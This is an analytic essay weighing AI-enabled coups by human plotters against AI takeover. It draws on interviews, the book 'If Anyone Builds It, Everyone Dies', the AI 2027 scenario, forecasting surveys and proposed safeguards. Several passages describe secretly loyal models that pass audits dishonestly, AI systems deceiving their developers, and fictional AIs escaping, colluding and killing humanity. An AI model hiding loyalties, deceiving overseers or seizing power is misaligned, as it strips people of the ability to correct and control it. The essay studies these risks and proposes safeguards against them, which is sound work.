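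There is less evidence that AI would be good at political strategy. In the AXRP interview, Davidson recalled a University of Zurich experiment in which AI accounts posed as people in a Reddit debating forum and were more persuasive than nearly all the human commenters. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought the researchers would probably never publish the experiment because they had broken the forum's rules. Davidson expects AI to learn long-term strategic planning later than coding or mathematics, because it is much harder to check whether a political plan was good.

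### President, general or chief executive?

The three most likely kinds of plotter would start with different advantages.

| Plotter | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Has lawful authority over the armed forces and can openly demand their obedience | Courts, legislators and officials can see what is happening and resist |
| Military commander | Already gives orders to troops and knows how the forces communicate | Controls only part of the forces, and other people choose and set up the AI |
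| Company executive | Gets the most powerful AI first and can change how it behaves | Has no authority over the armed forces, so any loyalty in their AI must stay hidden |

Davidson thinks a company executive would face a much harder technical problem than a president, because the executive would have to keep the AI's loyalty secret, while a president might demand it openly. If anyone kept a copy of a secretly loyal model, somebody might discover the loyalty five years later with a better test. The company would have to destroy or hide copies of the model and records of its training, and hope that no employee had noticed the loyalty.

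Filan asked whether an admiral might get automated units to follow him instead of the president. Davidson thought the people who bought the systems or set up their software would be better placed to do this than the officers who commanded them. Inside an AI company, the staff who give a model its final training may likewise be better placed than the chief executive. They could insert a loyalty without the chief executive's knowledge, especially if they could see the code for the tests the model had to pass.

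Few companies have seized power. American fruit companies helped bring about coups in poor countries, but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage one. An arms manufacturer would need soldiers to operate its weapons, and a country usually buys from several manufacturers. Automated weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If one company's AI designed all the weapons, the protection of having several suppliers would disappear too.

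### Would the plot work?

An executive with a secretly loyal chatbot would still be a long way from controlling an army. Davidson doesn't expect a general-purpose model to run every drone and tank. Armed forces would use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and the loyal model would have to design all of them so that one person could eventually take control. Contractors might review the designs separately, with their own engineers or other AI, and notice the flaws. Military security staff already look for Chinese sabotage and might find an executive's sabotage in the same way. Davidson accepts that the task might be impossible.

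Filan suggested that executives might also fear their own AI. An AI that can hide its loyalty to an executive from everyone else might be hiding its own goals from the executive. An executive who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would still be taking a 5% chance of helping AI systems take over, despite already having a comfortable life.

Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the model had presumably accepted most of that risk already, and that training the model to be loyal wouldn't obviously make it more likely to have other goals. Filan pointed out that a coup would also require the company to spread its AI more widely than it otherwise would. Davidson agreed that this might stop an executive who took misalignment seriously. But he didn't expect most companies to be that worried, which would make a coup more likely even if its leaders were wrong to trust their AI.

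The armed forces might also adopt AI too slowly for a coup to be possible. Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this objection in an interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, because military procurement is slow and existing suppliers resist new technology. Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because its leaders feared Germany would get the bomb first. She was more worried about a military that moved slowly for years and then rushed, because it would have little practice at checking AI. She also thought automating a small part of the forces could be enough for a coup if the plotters controlled what everyone else believed.

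Hadshar's reply shows that a coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, but without one the plotters would again need to win over human soldiers or at least keep them passive. If they had only a few automated battalions in a mostly human army, they would have to win the contest over expectations that Singh describes. American soldiers who strongly expect one another to defend the Constitution would be harder to bluff than soldiers in a country with a history of coups.

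Partly because of these difficulties, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was only about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thought already autocratic leaders, such as those in China and Russia, were much more likely to use AI to make their power permanent, because they had less opposition left to remove.

### From one country to the world

A coup in the country that led in AI could affect people everywhere, whereas a coup in a small country would be a disaster for its people but give the plotters little power over anyone else.

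Davidson thinks the United States would probably not dominate the world completely if Americans continued to share power among themselves, because its AI companies would compete for foreign customers and many influential people would oppose dominating friendly countries such as Britain.

A dictator could overrule both groups. He could make every company charge foreigners the highest price they could pay, or forbid the sale of the best systems, and he could ignore allies' interests. This would make it easier to stop the country's technology from spreading, which Davidson thought a leader must do to outgrow the rest of the world. Someone who has seized one country may also be more inclined than most people to try to seize others.

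Davidson suggests that a dictatorship might be efficient enough to keep the lead if the dictator left most economic decisions to companies and markets and had loyal AI make the important ones. Davidson hadn't studied whether this would work.

A dictator who took full control of the country would still need an economy that could outgrow everyone else's or a way to defeat nuclear deterrence before he could dominate other countries, and a coup would give him neither. Avoiding a coup does not guarantee restraint either, since an elected American government already wants global technological dominance. But Americans can still object to how an elected government pursues that goal, and can vote it out.

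### Could power concentrate without a coup?

Hadshar thinks coups are only part of the danger. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said that she and Davidson both worry about wealth and people's ability to understand what is happening, but that she gives these more weight than he does. She expects the danger to be greatest when these problems combine with attempts to seize power.

In one future she imagines for the United States, elections continue. Political parties help choose their candidates using AI from large technology companies, which is biased towards people the companies like. Almost nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of very wealthy people decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what everyone else believes.

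Wealth could give a few people this much influence because AI would make labour much easier to buy. A billionaire who wants a million workers today has to find, train, organise and persuade them. With AI, he could buy computing power and run more copies of the AI instead. Most people would lose the power to strike. Governments might also need them less, as Kulveit and his co-authors warned.

Hadshar compares this with countries that depend on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. One explanation is that Norway was already democratic when it found oil, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. Another is that Norway depends less on oil, in which case today's democracies could be at risk if almost all their revenue eventually comes from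 AI. Three examples are too few to tell which explanation is right.

People might also fail to notice how much power they were losing. Hadshar expects AI to increasingly decide what people read, because there will be too much information to follow without it. The companies that run the AI could make small changes to it in their own favour, while keeping better models to study their opponents. Qureshi objected that people have worried about misinformation for as long as there has been information, and cited research finding that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources. Hadshar agreed that AI might make it easier to find the truth. She was more concerned about the few people who act as checks on power, such as judges and journalists, than about the average reader.

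Qureshi was doubtful mainly because almost nobody wants a handful of people to control everything, and most people who are powerful now don't want it either. Hadshar answered that events might move too fast for opponents to organise, or that opponents might not understand the danger in time. She added that AI companies and the American government were already pursuing their own advantage, even though this encouraged others to race. Her example shows that people can move towards an outcome hardly anyone wants, but not that they would continue once the danger was obvious.

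If AI replaces office work before robots can do manual work, manual workers could become more valuable for a while. Hadshar thinks people might use that period to strengthen their institutions.

### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose different protections for different kinds of coup.

| Kind of coup | What the plotter does | Main proposed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Has military AI obey one leader whatever the law says | Divide command among many officers, or require several people to approve major orders |
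| Secret loyalty | Hides a loyalty in the AI that designs or runs weapons | Use AI from several independent companies, and audit it |
| Hacking | Disables or takes over automated forces | Use the best hacking AI to repair important systems before releasing it widely |
| Secret weapons production | Builds a private robot army | Have several government bodies oversee weapons research and any factory that could switch to making weapons |
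| Political takeover | Uses exclusive AI advice, propaganda and obedient officials | Share the same AI with legislators from every major party, auditors and, where possible, the public |

AI companies could also make it harder to change their models secretly. They could have several people review all the code, and divide training among separate teams. They could record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and regularly check the model against it to detect later changes. Davidson also suggested giving a copy of each model to a secure outside body, which could test it again years later with better methods.

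Using AI from two companies could greatly reduce the risk from secret loyalties. One company's system might control a robot while the other's could shut it down. If each system had an independent 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty, the chance that both did would be 1%, and both would also have to be loyal to the same plotter. The benefit would be smaller if the companies shared data or if one spy had access to both. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against merging the laboratories into one national project unless other dangers require it. They accept that a single project could make models harder to steal and reduce the pressure to race.

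A determined president could try to remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that some would be hard for one person to remove, such as contract terms that a company enforces through the AI itself. They also think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even imperfect protections could prevent most attempts.

The hardest rule to write may be the one that tells AI to obey the law. Filan worried that this rule could make governments too stable, since an army of perfectly law-abiding robots would have stopped the colonists who broke British law to found the United States. Davidson agreed that this was a serious problem and said there was no neutral choice. Once a country automates its army, the developers have already decided, perhaps unintentionally, what the army will do if California tries to secede or if the president and the courts disagree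 about what is legal.

Developers could train military AI to follow whatever the Supreme Court decides, but then the judges could stage a coup. Davidson suggested asking the AI to predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith. That would prevent the judges from simply ordering a coup, but it would leave the AI to decide what good faith means.

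## Why do Yudkowsky and others still expect AI systems to end up in control?

A president with a robot army and an executive with a secretly loyal model both need AI systems that keep obeying them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will not keep obeying its builders. They expect it to take control and everyone on Earth to die, whichever company or country builds it. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky made much the same forecast when he debated Hanson in 2008.

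### Why wouldn't the builder gain the power?

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find the line that makes it misbehave. To make a large AI model, developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or knows how to read the model's goals from them. In the online *Resources for Chapter 2* of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, and warn that many common assumptions about machines don't hold for it.

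Training also rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well for reasons its developers never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Our ancestors did better if they liked sweet food, because sugar gave them energy to survive and have children. Their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. Someone who knew only what evolution rewarded would have struggled to predict either invention. An AI might likewise pick up preferences that lead to good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it has more options.

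In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo described how this could happen inside a company. If the company grades its AI systems on how impressive their research is and penalises the lies it catches, it rewards success and not getting caught, even though it wants the systems to be honest and follow instructions. The systems may therefore come to care about success, science, cooperating with their own copies and appearing to be good. He compared them to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve your problem but cares more about whatever his pay depends on.

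A superintelligence with goals like these could be dangerous without hating anyone. It could use the land, energy and computers that people rely on, and it would have reason to stop people from changing its goals or building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose the resulting conflict as easily as the best human players lose to a modern chess program. People can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

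Yudkowsky and Soares argue that more careful developers wouldn't solve the problem, because they would have only one chance. Developers can retrain a chatbot that misbehaves because it can't stop them. A superintelligence could stop them, so their methods would have to work on it the first time, after being tested only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. They see no benefit in a responsible country building it first, because they think that country would lose control too.

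*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* makes a related argument but separates control from alignment. An AI that shared a would-be ruler's values might still refuse his orders if it thought it could achieve the same ends better without him. He would have to be able to direct the system and shut it down, and the essay argues that developers are much closer to building superintelligence than to having that ability.

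The first step of the argument, that developers can't specify an AI's goals exactly, is the least controversial. Kokotajlo pointed out that models such as ChatGPT and Claude still sometimes lie to people, although their developers have tried to stop this. The inference that an AI's goals will therefore leave no room for humans is much less certain, and most critics of the book attack that inference.

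### One superintelligence or several?

The book includes a story about a single AI, Sable, that escapes from its developer. Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for this choice in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, part of the book's online supplement. A story about rival factions of AI systems would have been harder to write. Their best guess is also that there is a threshold somewhere between today's AI and AI that can develop its own technology, and that one system will cross it first.

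They repeat the comparison with a nuclear reaction that Yudkowsky had made to Christiano, in which a tiny difference decides whether the reaction dies away or keeps growing. They also point out that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap, and ChatGPT both had almost no rivals when they appeared. ChatGPT is a weak example because Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots within four months, and OpenAI couldn't have prevented it. An AI that crossed a threshold first would also have to exploit its advantage before others followed.

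Yudkowsky and others accept that there may be no such threshold and that companies may improve their AI at a similar pace. They don't think this would save anyone, because a group of AI systems could carry out a plan to empower themselves at humanity's expense just as one system could.

Hanson had argued that AI systems would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to exclude humans without damaging those rights. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that human societies also have laws, but those laws protect animals only as much as humans want them to. People did not respect the dodo's property, and until fairly recently they often did not respect that of people from other cultures. Superhuman AI systems would have no reason to include humans in their treaties if humans had nothing to offer them.

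That condition would not hold at first. While people still run the power stations and chip factories, AI systems need their cooperation and have a reason to keep agreements with them. Systems with different owners might also find it hard to trust one another, since they couldn't necessarily inspect each other's code and their owners would be watching for collusion. So the argument is strongest for the period after robots have replaced human workers.

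*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives more weight to the possibility of a lasting balance between AI systems. If one AI is going to win, it makes sense to slow the race and focus on aligning it, which the essay describes as roughly the stated strategy of the leading Western laboratories. But several AI systems might keep competing and cooperating for a long time, and might copy themselves until resources ran short, much as populations grow in Malthus's theory. Aligning one system would then do much less to determine the future, because the others would still be there.

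### The polarity problem

Suppose an AI that seeks power does come into existence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, call the question of how likely it is to end up as the only one "the polarity problem". They assume that the first such AI would want to disable any potential rival before it could interfere, and that the second would try to defend itself. The first ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

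Attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers anyone unprepared. Lag is how far the second AI is behind the first, and defence time is how long the second AI needs to protect itself. Takeoff time doesn't appear because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs.

Suppose the second AI lags the first by seven weeks, the recent median lead in Epoch AI's public rankings. If an attack takes 30 days, the first AI wins before the second finishes its takeoff, so it doesn't matter how quickly the second could prepare a defence. If an attack takes 100 days, the second AI survives as long as it can prepare a defence in less than 51 days. Faster progress could still help the leader in this model, because a more capable AI would probably need less time to attack while the lag in days stayed the same.

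Since nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also use probability distributions for them. If the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, the first AI almost certainly ends up alone. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3, its chance of ending up alone is about 0.3%. The model can therefore produce almost any probability, depending on the averages assumed.

They tentatively argue for values that favour a single winner, partly because hacking tends to favour the attacker when both sides have made only a small effort. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender has not fixed the flaw the attacker found. Even if the defender has fixed 95 of the flaws, an attacker that finds ten at random has about a 42% chance of finding one that still works. The defender gains the advantage only when it can find nearly all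 the flaws, which a very capable AI might be able to do. More AGI projects would also shorten the lag.

Hacking alone may not permanently disempower anyone, though. An AI trying to defeat a nuclear-armed state and its AI systems would have as much trouble with submarines and mobile missiles as a human government would. If it needed years to overcome them, rival AI systems that were only weeks behind would catch up before it succeeded.

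Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single dominant system would probably not be aligned, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would side with humanity. With 20 systems, the chance that at least one is aligned would be 88%.

That figure assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If every developer used similar training methods, the systems might nearly all be aligned or nearly all be misaligned, and extra systems would add little safety. A few aligned systems might also be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could also die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems.

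### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo takes both AI takeover and human takeover seriously. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival that has stolen one of its models. By the third quarter of 2027, AI does all of OpenBrain's research. Staff then find signs that the latest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A small committee of company leaders and government officials must choose between a quick fix and a thorough one that would shrink the American lead.

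In the "race" ending, the committee chooses the quick fix. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's, and this successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government. The United States and China let their AI systems build robot factories in special economic zones because each fears what the other will do if it slows down. The two countries' systems eventually negotiate a peace treaty under which a new AI they designed together will replace them both. The governments believe the new AI will enforce the treaty, but it serves a compromise between the two misaligned systems' goals. In 2030, when it no longer needs humans, it kills them with biological weapons.

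This ending combines features of both sides of the polarity problem. Two AI systems make a bargain that leaves humans out, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and the bargain produces a single AI.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, who confirm that Agent-4 is misaligned and shut it down. OpenBrain trains replacements that reason in readable English, while the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies. The last replacement is superintelligent and obeys the committee. It makes a deal with the Chinese AI, which is still misaligned and betrays its own government. China's regime falls, and a world government led by the United States follows. Most people become very rich, but only because the few who control the superintelligence choose to share.

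Kokotajlo did not think the two endings were equally likely. He told 80,000 Hours later in 2025 that he and his colleagues had written each period as the most plausible continuation of the last, and that their first draft ended in AI takeover. They wrote the other ending by assuming an acceptable outcome and looking for the smallest change that could lead to it. He said this ending required humanity to be quite lucky and was not a plan he recommended, although he thought many people at AI companies were in effect aiming for it. His estimate of about a 70% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe also puts him closer to Yudkowsky than to Davidson.

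In the same interview, Kokotajlo explained why he expects power to become concentrated whether or not alignment works. He expects only one to five companies to matter, because large training runs and data centres have such great advantages. If each company has one to three leading models and runs a million copies of each, the values of about ten minds could decide almost everything. At present nobody can choose those values. If developers learn how to, he thinks the choice could fall to between one and a hundred people, beginning with the chief executives.

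He counts all the copies of a model as one mind. Hundreds of AI agents acted together in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that many copies can behave like a single actor, at least for a while. If copies with different tasks and owners came to pursue different goals, ten models could create far more than ten centres of power.

Kokotajlo's preferred solution is to give everyone a say in the values of AI models, even though there may be only a few models. People would vote on those values, or each person would have an AI representative to negotiate for them. This could prevent a human takeover only if developers first learned how to give an AI the values that people voted for.

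### Would a human takeover last?

A small group that used AI to seize power might later lose that power to the AI. This possibility came up when Davidson and colleagues discussed AI-enabled coups with their readers online. One reader argued that if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, preventing coups could do more harm than good, because a successful coup might end the race that makes AI takeover likely.

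Suppose that, without any coups, AI would take over in 30 of 100 possible futures and nobody would take over in the other 70. If coups happened in ten of these futures, spread evenly, they would replace three AI takeovers. The reader considers an AI takeover ten times as bad as a human one, so the ten coups would do less harm than the three AI takeovers they replaced. But if fewer than one in ten of the coups replaced an AI takeover, they would make matters worse overall.

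Finnveden replied that coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over. He argued that people who stage a coup have to rely on their AI and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, because most people oppose the coup. This would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. If the AI hands power to the coup leader instead, that is evidence that alignment was already going well and that AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

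Another participant doubted that success would be such good evidence, because a misaligned AI that had used humans to take over the United States might go on finding them useful. What the coup leader can infer from remaining in place depends on how likely a misaligned AI would be to remove him at once. If he starts with a 50% chance that his AI is misaligned, and a misaligned AI would have removed him at once in 80% of cases, his survival lowers that chance to about 17%. If it would have kept him as a figurehead in 80% of cases, the chance falls only to about 44%.

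Finnveden agreed this was a good point and said it was partly a matter of definition. If AI systems are almost certain to end up in control and keep a human leader only because he is useful in foreign affairs, one could call the result either a human takeover or an AI takeover. He wouldn't necessarily know which had happened.

They also disagreed about whether a coup would end the international race. Finnveden thought a country with a big lead and AI good enough for a coup could probably soon defeat its foreign rivals as well. He accepted that this wouldn't work if the race was close. The new ruler would then still be under pressure to deploy more powerful AI before he could trust it.

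Davidson added that plotters would make AI takeover much more likely. They might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass audits dishonestly, deploy one company's AI throughout the armed forces, or follow an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it. A misaligned AI could also divide its opponents by offering ambitious people more power in return for their help, as he believed the conquistadors had done.

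A coup leader's power would therefore last only if his AI's loyalty did, including after it had become far more capable than he was.

### Why do some people worry more about human rulers?

A review in Lawfare argues that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People who fear human rulers more than AI usually give more hopeful answers to at least one of these questions.

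Developers may not have to align a superintelligence directly. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* argues that methods similar to today's could probably produce reasonably safe AI systems about as smart as the best humans, and that these systems could then work out how to build a safe superintelligence. The essay claims only that this is possible. One commenter thought it missed the book's point. If you warned that a billion people would die if a nuclear power launched most of its weapons, he said, it would be pedantic to reply that the country might fire them all into the ocean.

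*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, criticises the same plan of using AI to solve alignment, and says Anthropic now seems to treat it as a central part of its strategy. They argue that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that people who can't solve the problem themselves may not recognise a false solution. This difficulty is serious, but more so for some kinds of work than others. People can often check an experiment or a proof that they could not have produced, and AI that did part of the research would still leave humans with less to do. The plan would fail if nobody could check solutions to the hardest part of alignment.

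In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson argues mostly from values. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from immoral behaviour. AI developers can choose training data that doesn't reward such behaviour, and they can monitor an AI's actions and even its thinking far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. This weakens the comparison between AI training and evolution, which had no intended outcome and no one checking its results. Davidson accepts that monitoring may be hard once AI is superhuman, but hopes that each generation of AI could help to check the next.

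He also accepts that an AI that has taken over is probably worse than the average AI, because the takeover suggests that alignment failed. But he thinks the takeover mainly shows a failure of corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that anything that cares strongly about outcomes has a reason to take over, whether its values are good or bad. An AI could therefore refuse human control and still have picked up fairly decent values in training.

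Davidson doubts that an AI would care about something completely alien, arguing in Forethought's version of the essay that humans and AI learn many of the same broad concepts because the world naturally divides up that way. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that an AI could understand a concept without caring about it, just as a con artist understands honesty. The systems in Kokotajlo's account also have goals that humans can understand, such as success and appearing good, and they take over anyway. Davidson's argument is therefore weaker as a reason to think an AI takeover is unlikely than as a reason to think it might be less terrible.

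A misaligned AI might also fail to take over. It would depend on human workers until it had enough robots, and if it acted too early, governments could cut off its electricity and chips. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AI avoids this by waiting until 2030. Waiting gives people more time to discover its goals, though in the scenario they trust it more each year.

Few readers persuaded by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* share its certainty. *Book Review*, which is sympathetic, says everyone would "probably" die if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions. *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* puts the odds of that low but expects AI to cause serious problems that call for global cooperation.

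Someone can reject the certainty in the book's title and still have good reason to fear AI more than human rulers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a small group seizes lasting power if AI systems stay under human control. If the chance of AI takeover is 60%, the overall chance of human takeover is only 8%, because it can happen only if humans keep control of AI. If the chance of AI takeover is 10%, the chance of human takeover is 18%. The two are equally likely when the chance of AI takeover is one in six, so on these numbers human takeover is the more likely danger only if alignment is quite likely to work.

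## What probabilities have been stated, and do they show a shift?

In August 2025, Tom Davidson told Daniel Filan on AXRP that he put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, and that his rough probability for AI takeover was about the same. Other forecasters have often estimated only one of these, or a different event such as human extinction. They have also used different assumptions and deadlines, so a higher number doesn't always mean a greater danger.

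### How Davidson reached 10%

Davidson thought some of the steps towards a coup were fairly likely. He expected very few companies to develop superintelligent AI. A government that tried could gain a lot of control over how they used it, and if no government did, the power would stay with chief executives who face few effective checks. He thought those executives would probably use AI to increase their own influence gradually. His example was Elon Musk, who he said was already changing the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views Musk liked.

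He was less sure that an executive would go on to do something extreme, such as ordering a secret loyalty, or that this would still be possible once the world had noticed the danger. He was also unsure that the plot would work technically. He suggested that there might be two such steps, with a chance of about 40% each:

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

Davidson gave no figure for the fairly likely steps, but a combined chance of 60% would reduce this further, to just under 10%.

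While explaining this, he began to think 10% might be too low, because a president and a company could each attempt a coup and perhaps the two risks should be added. If each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one successful coup would be 19%. He called the estimate "very made up" because the two 40% figures are guesses, as is the 10% they support. He set no deadline and didn't explain how he had arrived at his figure for AI takeover.

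### What did AI safety researchers expect in 2020?

Some of the best early evidence about who might end up in control comes from a survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios:

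- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all control over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, other than in such a war.

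The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for each of the five and 25% for "other scenarios", because a few people gave very high answers. Respondents' median total for the three scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals was 50%.

In 2020, specialists already gave human misuse about as much weight as a lone superintelligence. But they may not have been expecting human rulers, because misuse could include a terrorist group using AI to design a plague, and the survey had no separate question about a person or group taking power.

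The researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave the lone AI scenario 5% or less and another quarter gave it 20% or more, while every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain"). In replies to readers of another posting of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the survey's designers accepted that the scenarios overlapped and said the results should serve only as signposts.

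In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the lone-AI scenario since their first year in the field, which is direct evidence of a shift away from it. Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents may have done so because they had come to think other disasters would happen first, not because they found a fast takeoff less plausible.

A lone AI's share of the total risk can fall even if a researcher thinks it is as dangerous as before. If she gives a 10% chance to catastrophe from a lone AI and 10% to all other AI catastrophes, the lone AI accounts for half of the total. If she later raises the others to 30%, its share falls to a quarter. Respondents were also reporting their earlier views from memory, and people who had left the field because they stopped worrying about AI were probably not on the mailing list.

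Earlier surveys can't fill this gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012–2014, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 550 people. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. These figures don't separate disasters caused by an AI system from those caused by the people who control it.

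A later and much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), came closer to the subject of power. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This figure isn't a probability, since people can be very concerned about an event they consider unlikely. The question was also about rulers controlling their own populations, which falls short of taking over the world.

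### Forecasting groups and betting markets

In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. According to the newsletter Future Matters, this was roughly four-fifths of the group's estimate of total risk from AI. That implies a total of about 31%, which leaves about 6% for every other kind of AI catastrophe, including any human dictatorship severe enough to count as existential. The group also gave a 38% chance of an AI catastrophe if somebody develops AGI by 2070. Eli Lifland, who published the results, later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo.

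Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a set of questions about the world five years after AGI. In February 2025 the forecast for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) was 7%. It had fallen to 3% on Metaculus by July, and was back up to 6% in November. The chance that an AI company would be a military power was 10% on Metaculus in February 2025. By November it was 6%, on the page for the question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*

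These changes are too small to show a trend. Each question had fewer than 60 forecasters in February, and the range shown around the 7% forecast was 2% to 16%. A few new forecasters, or a few existing ones changing their answers, could have moved that forecast from 7% to 3% and back.

More recent forecasts cover who will build AGI and what will follow. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the first AGI will be built by a group within a for-profit company, and an 11% chance that the group will be part of a government project. They evidently expect a company to build AGI first but not to go on to dominate the economy. One reason may be that they don't expect very fast growth. Their median forecast for the world's average growth rate five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, and at that rate output takes almost ten years to double. In Davidson's account of how one country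 could outgrow the rest, output has to double every couple of years.

Metaculus forecasters also gave only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. So if the questions about companies leave out futures in which humans are extinct, correcting for this would hardly change the answers. The 1% may be too low, because no one would be alive to gain points for correctly predicting extinction. It also doesn't include the chance of a takeover in which people survive.

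Bettors on Manifold, where people trade with play money, gave a much higher probability for a single dominant AI. In December 2025 the market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* stood at 64%, apparently with only 18 traders. They were betting on whether the first superintelligence would become more powerful than any single government before a second superintelligence existed. The market's title uses the word "singleton" for this, but an AI could be stronger than the American government and still weaker than the United States, China and Europe together. The AI might also obey a company or a state. A 64% chance of this event is therefore compatible with a low chance of AI takeover.

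### Estimates by individuals

In an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The 24-point difference could include wars, dictatorships and other permanent mistakes, but he didn't estimate the chance of human takeover separately.

Kokotajlo's best-known figure is a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong", which he gives in The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a podcast interview from July. In the programme's description, this becomes a 70% chance of human extinction, a narrower event. The broader wording is safer because Kokotajlo's scenarios include futures that he considers terrible but that people survive.

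In October 2025 his team at the AI Futures Project also estimated the chance that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator if there were no AI takeover. Members' guesses ranged from 2% to 20%, and they thought the chance would be higher if it included a group seizing power together.

In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) put an 80% chance on historians agreeing by 2060 that humanity had faced a greater than 33% risk of catastrophe between 2025 and 2055. By catastrophe they mean the death of more than 95% of the people alive in 2025. The 80% is their confidence in what historians will conclude, not the probability of the catastrophe itself. They attribute most of the risk to AI, including malicious use and autonomous weapons as well as AI systems that escape control.

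| Who and when | Event | Condition or deadline | Estimate | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | A single hostile AI takes over the world | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | 10–12.5% (median) | One AI system |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | People deliberately misuse AI, outside a war | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | 10–12.5% (median) | Some humans, or nobody |
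| Samotsvety, 2022, in Future Matters | Existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover | By 2100 | 25% | AI systems |
| Samotsvety, 2022, in Future Matters | Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by 2070 | 38% | Mostly AI systems |
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover | No deadline | 22% | AI systems |
| Davidson, August 2025, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States | No deadline | about 10% | A person or small group |
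| Davidson, August 2025, on AXRP | AI takeover | No deadline | about 10% | AI systems |
| AI Futures Project, October 2025 | A chief executive becomes dictator | No AI takeover | 2–20% | One person |
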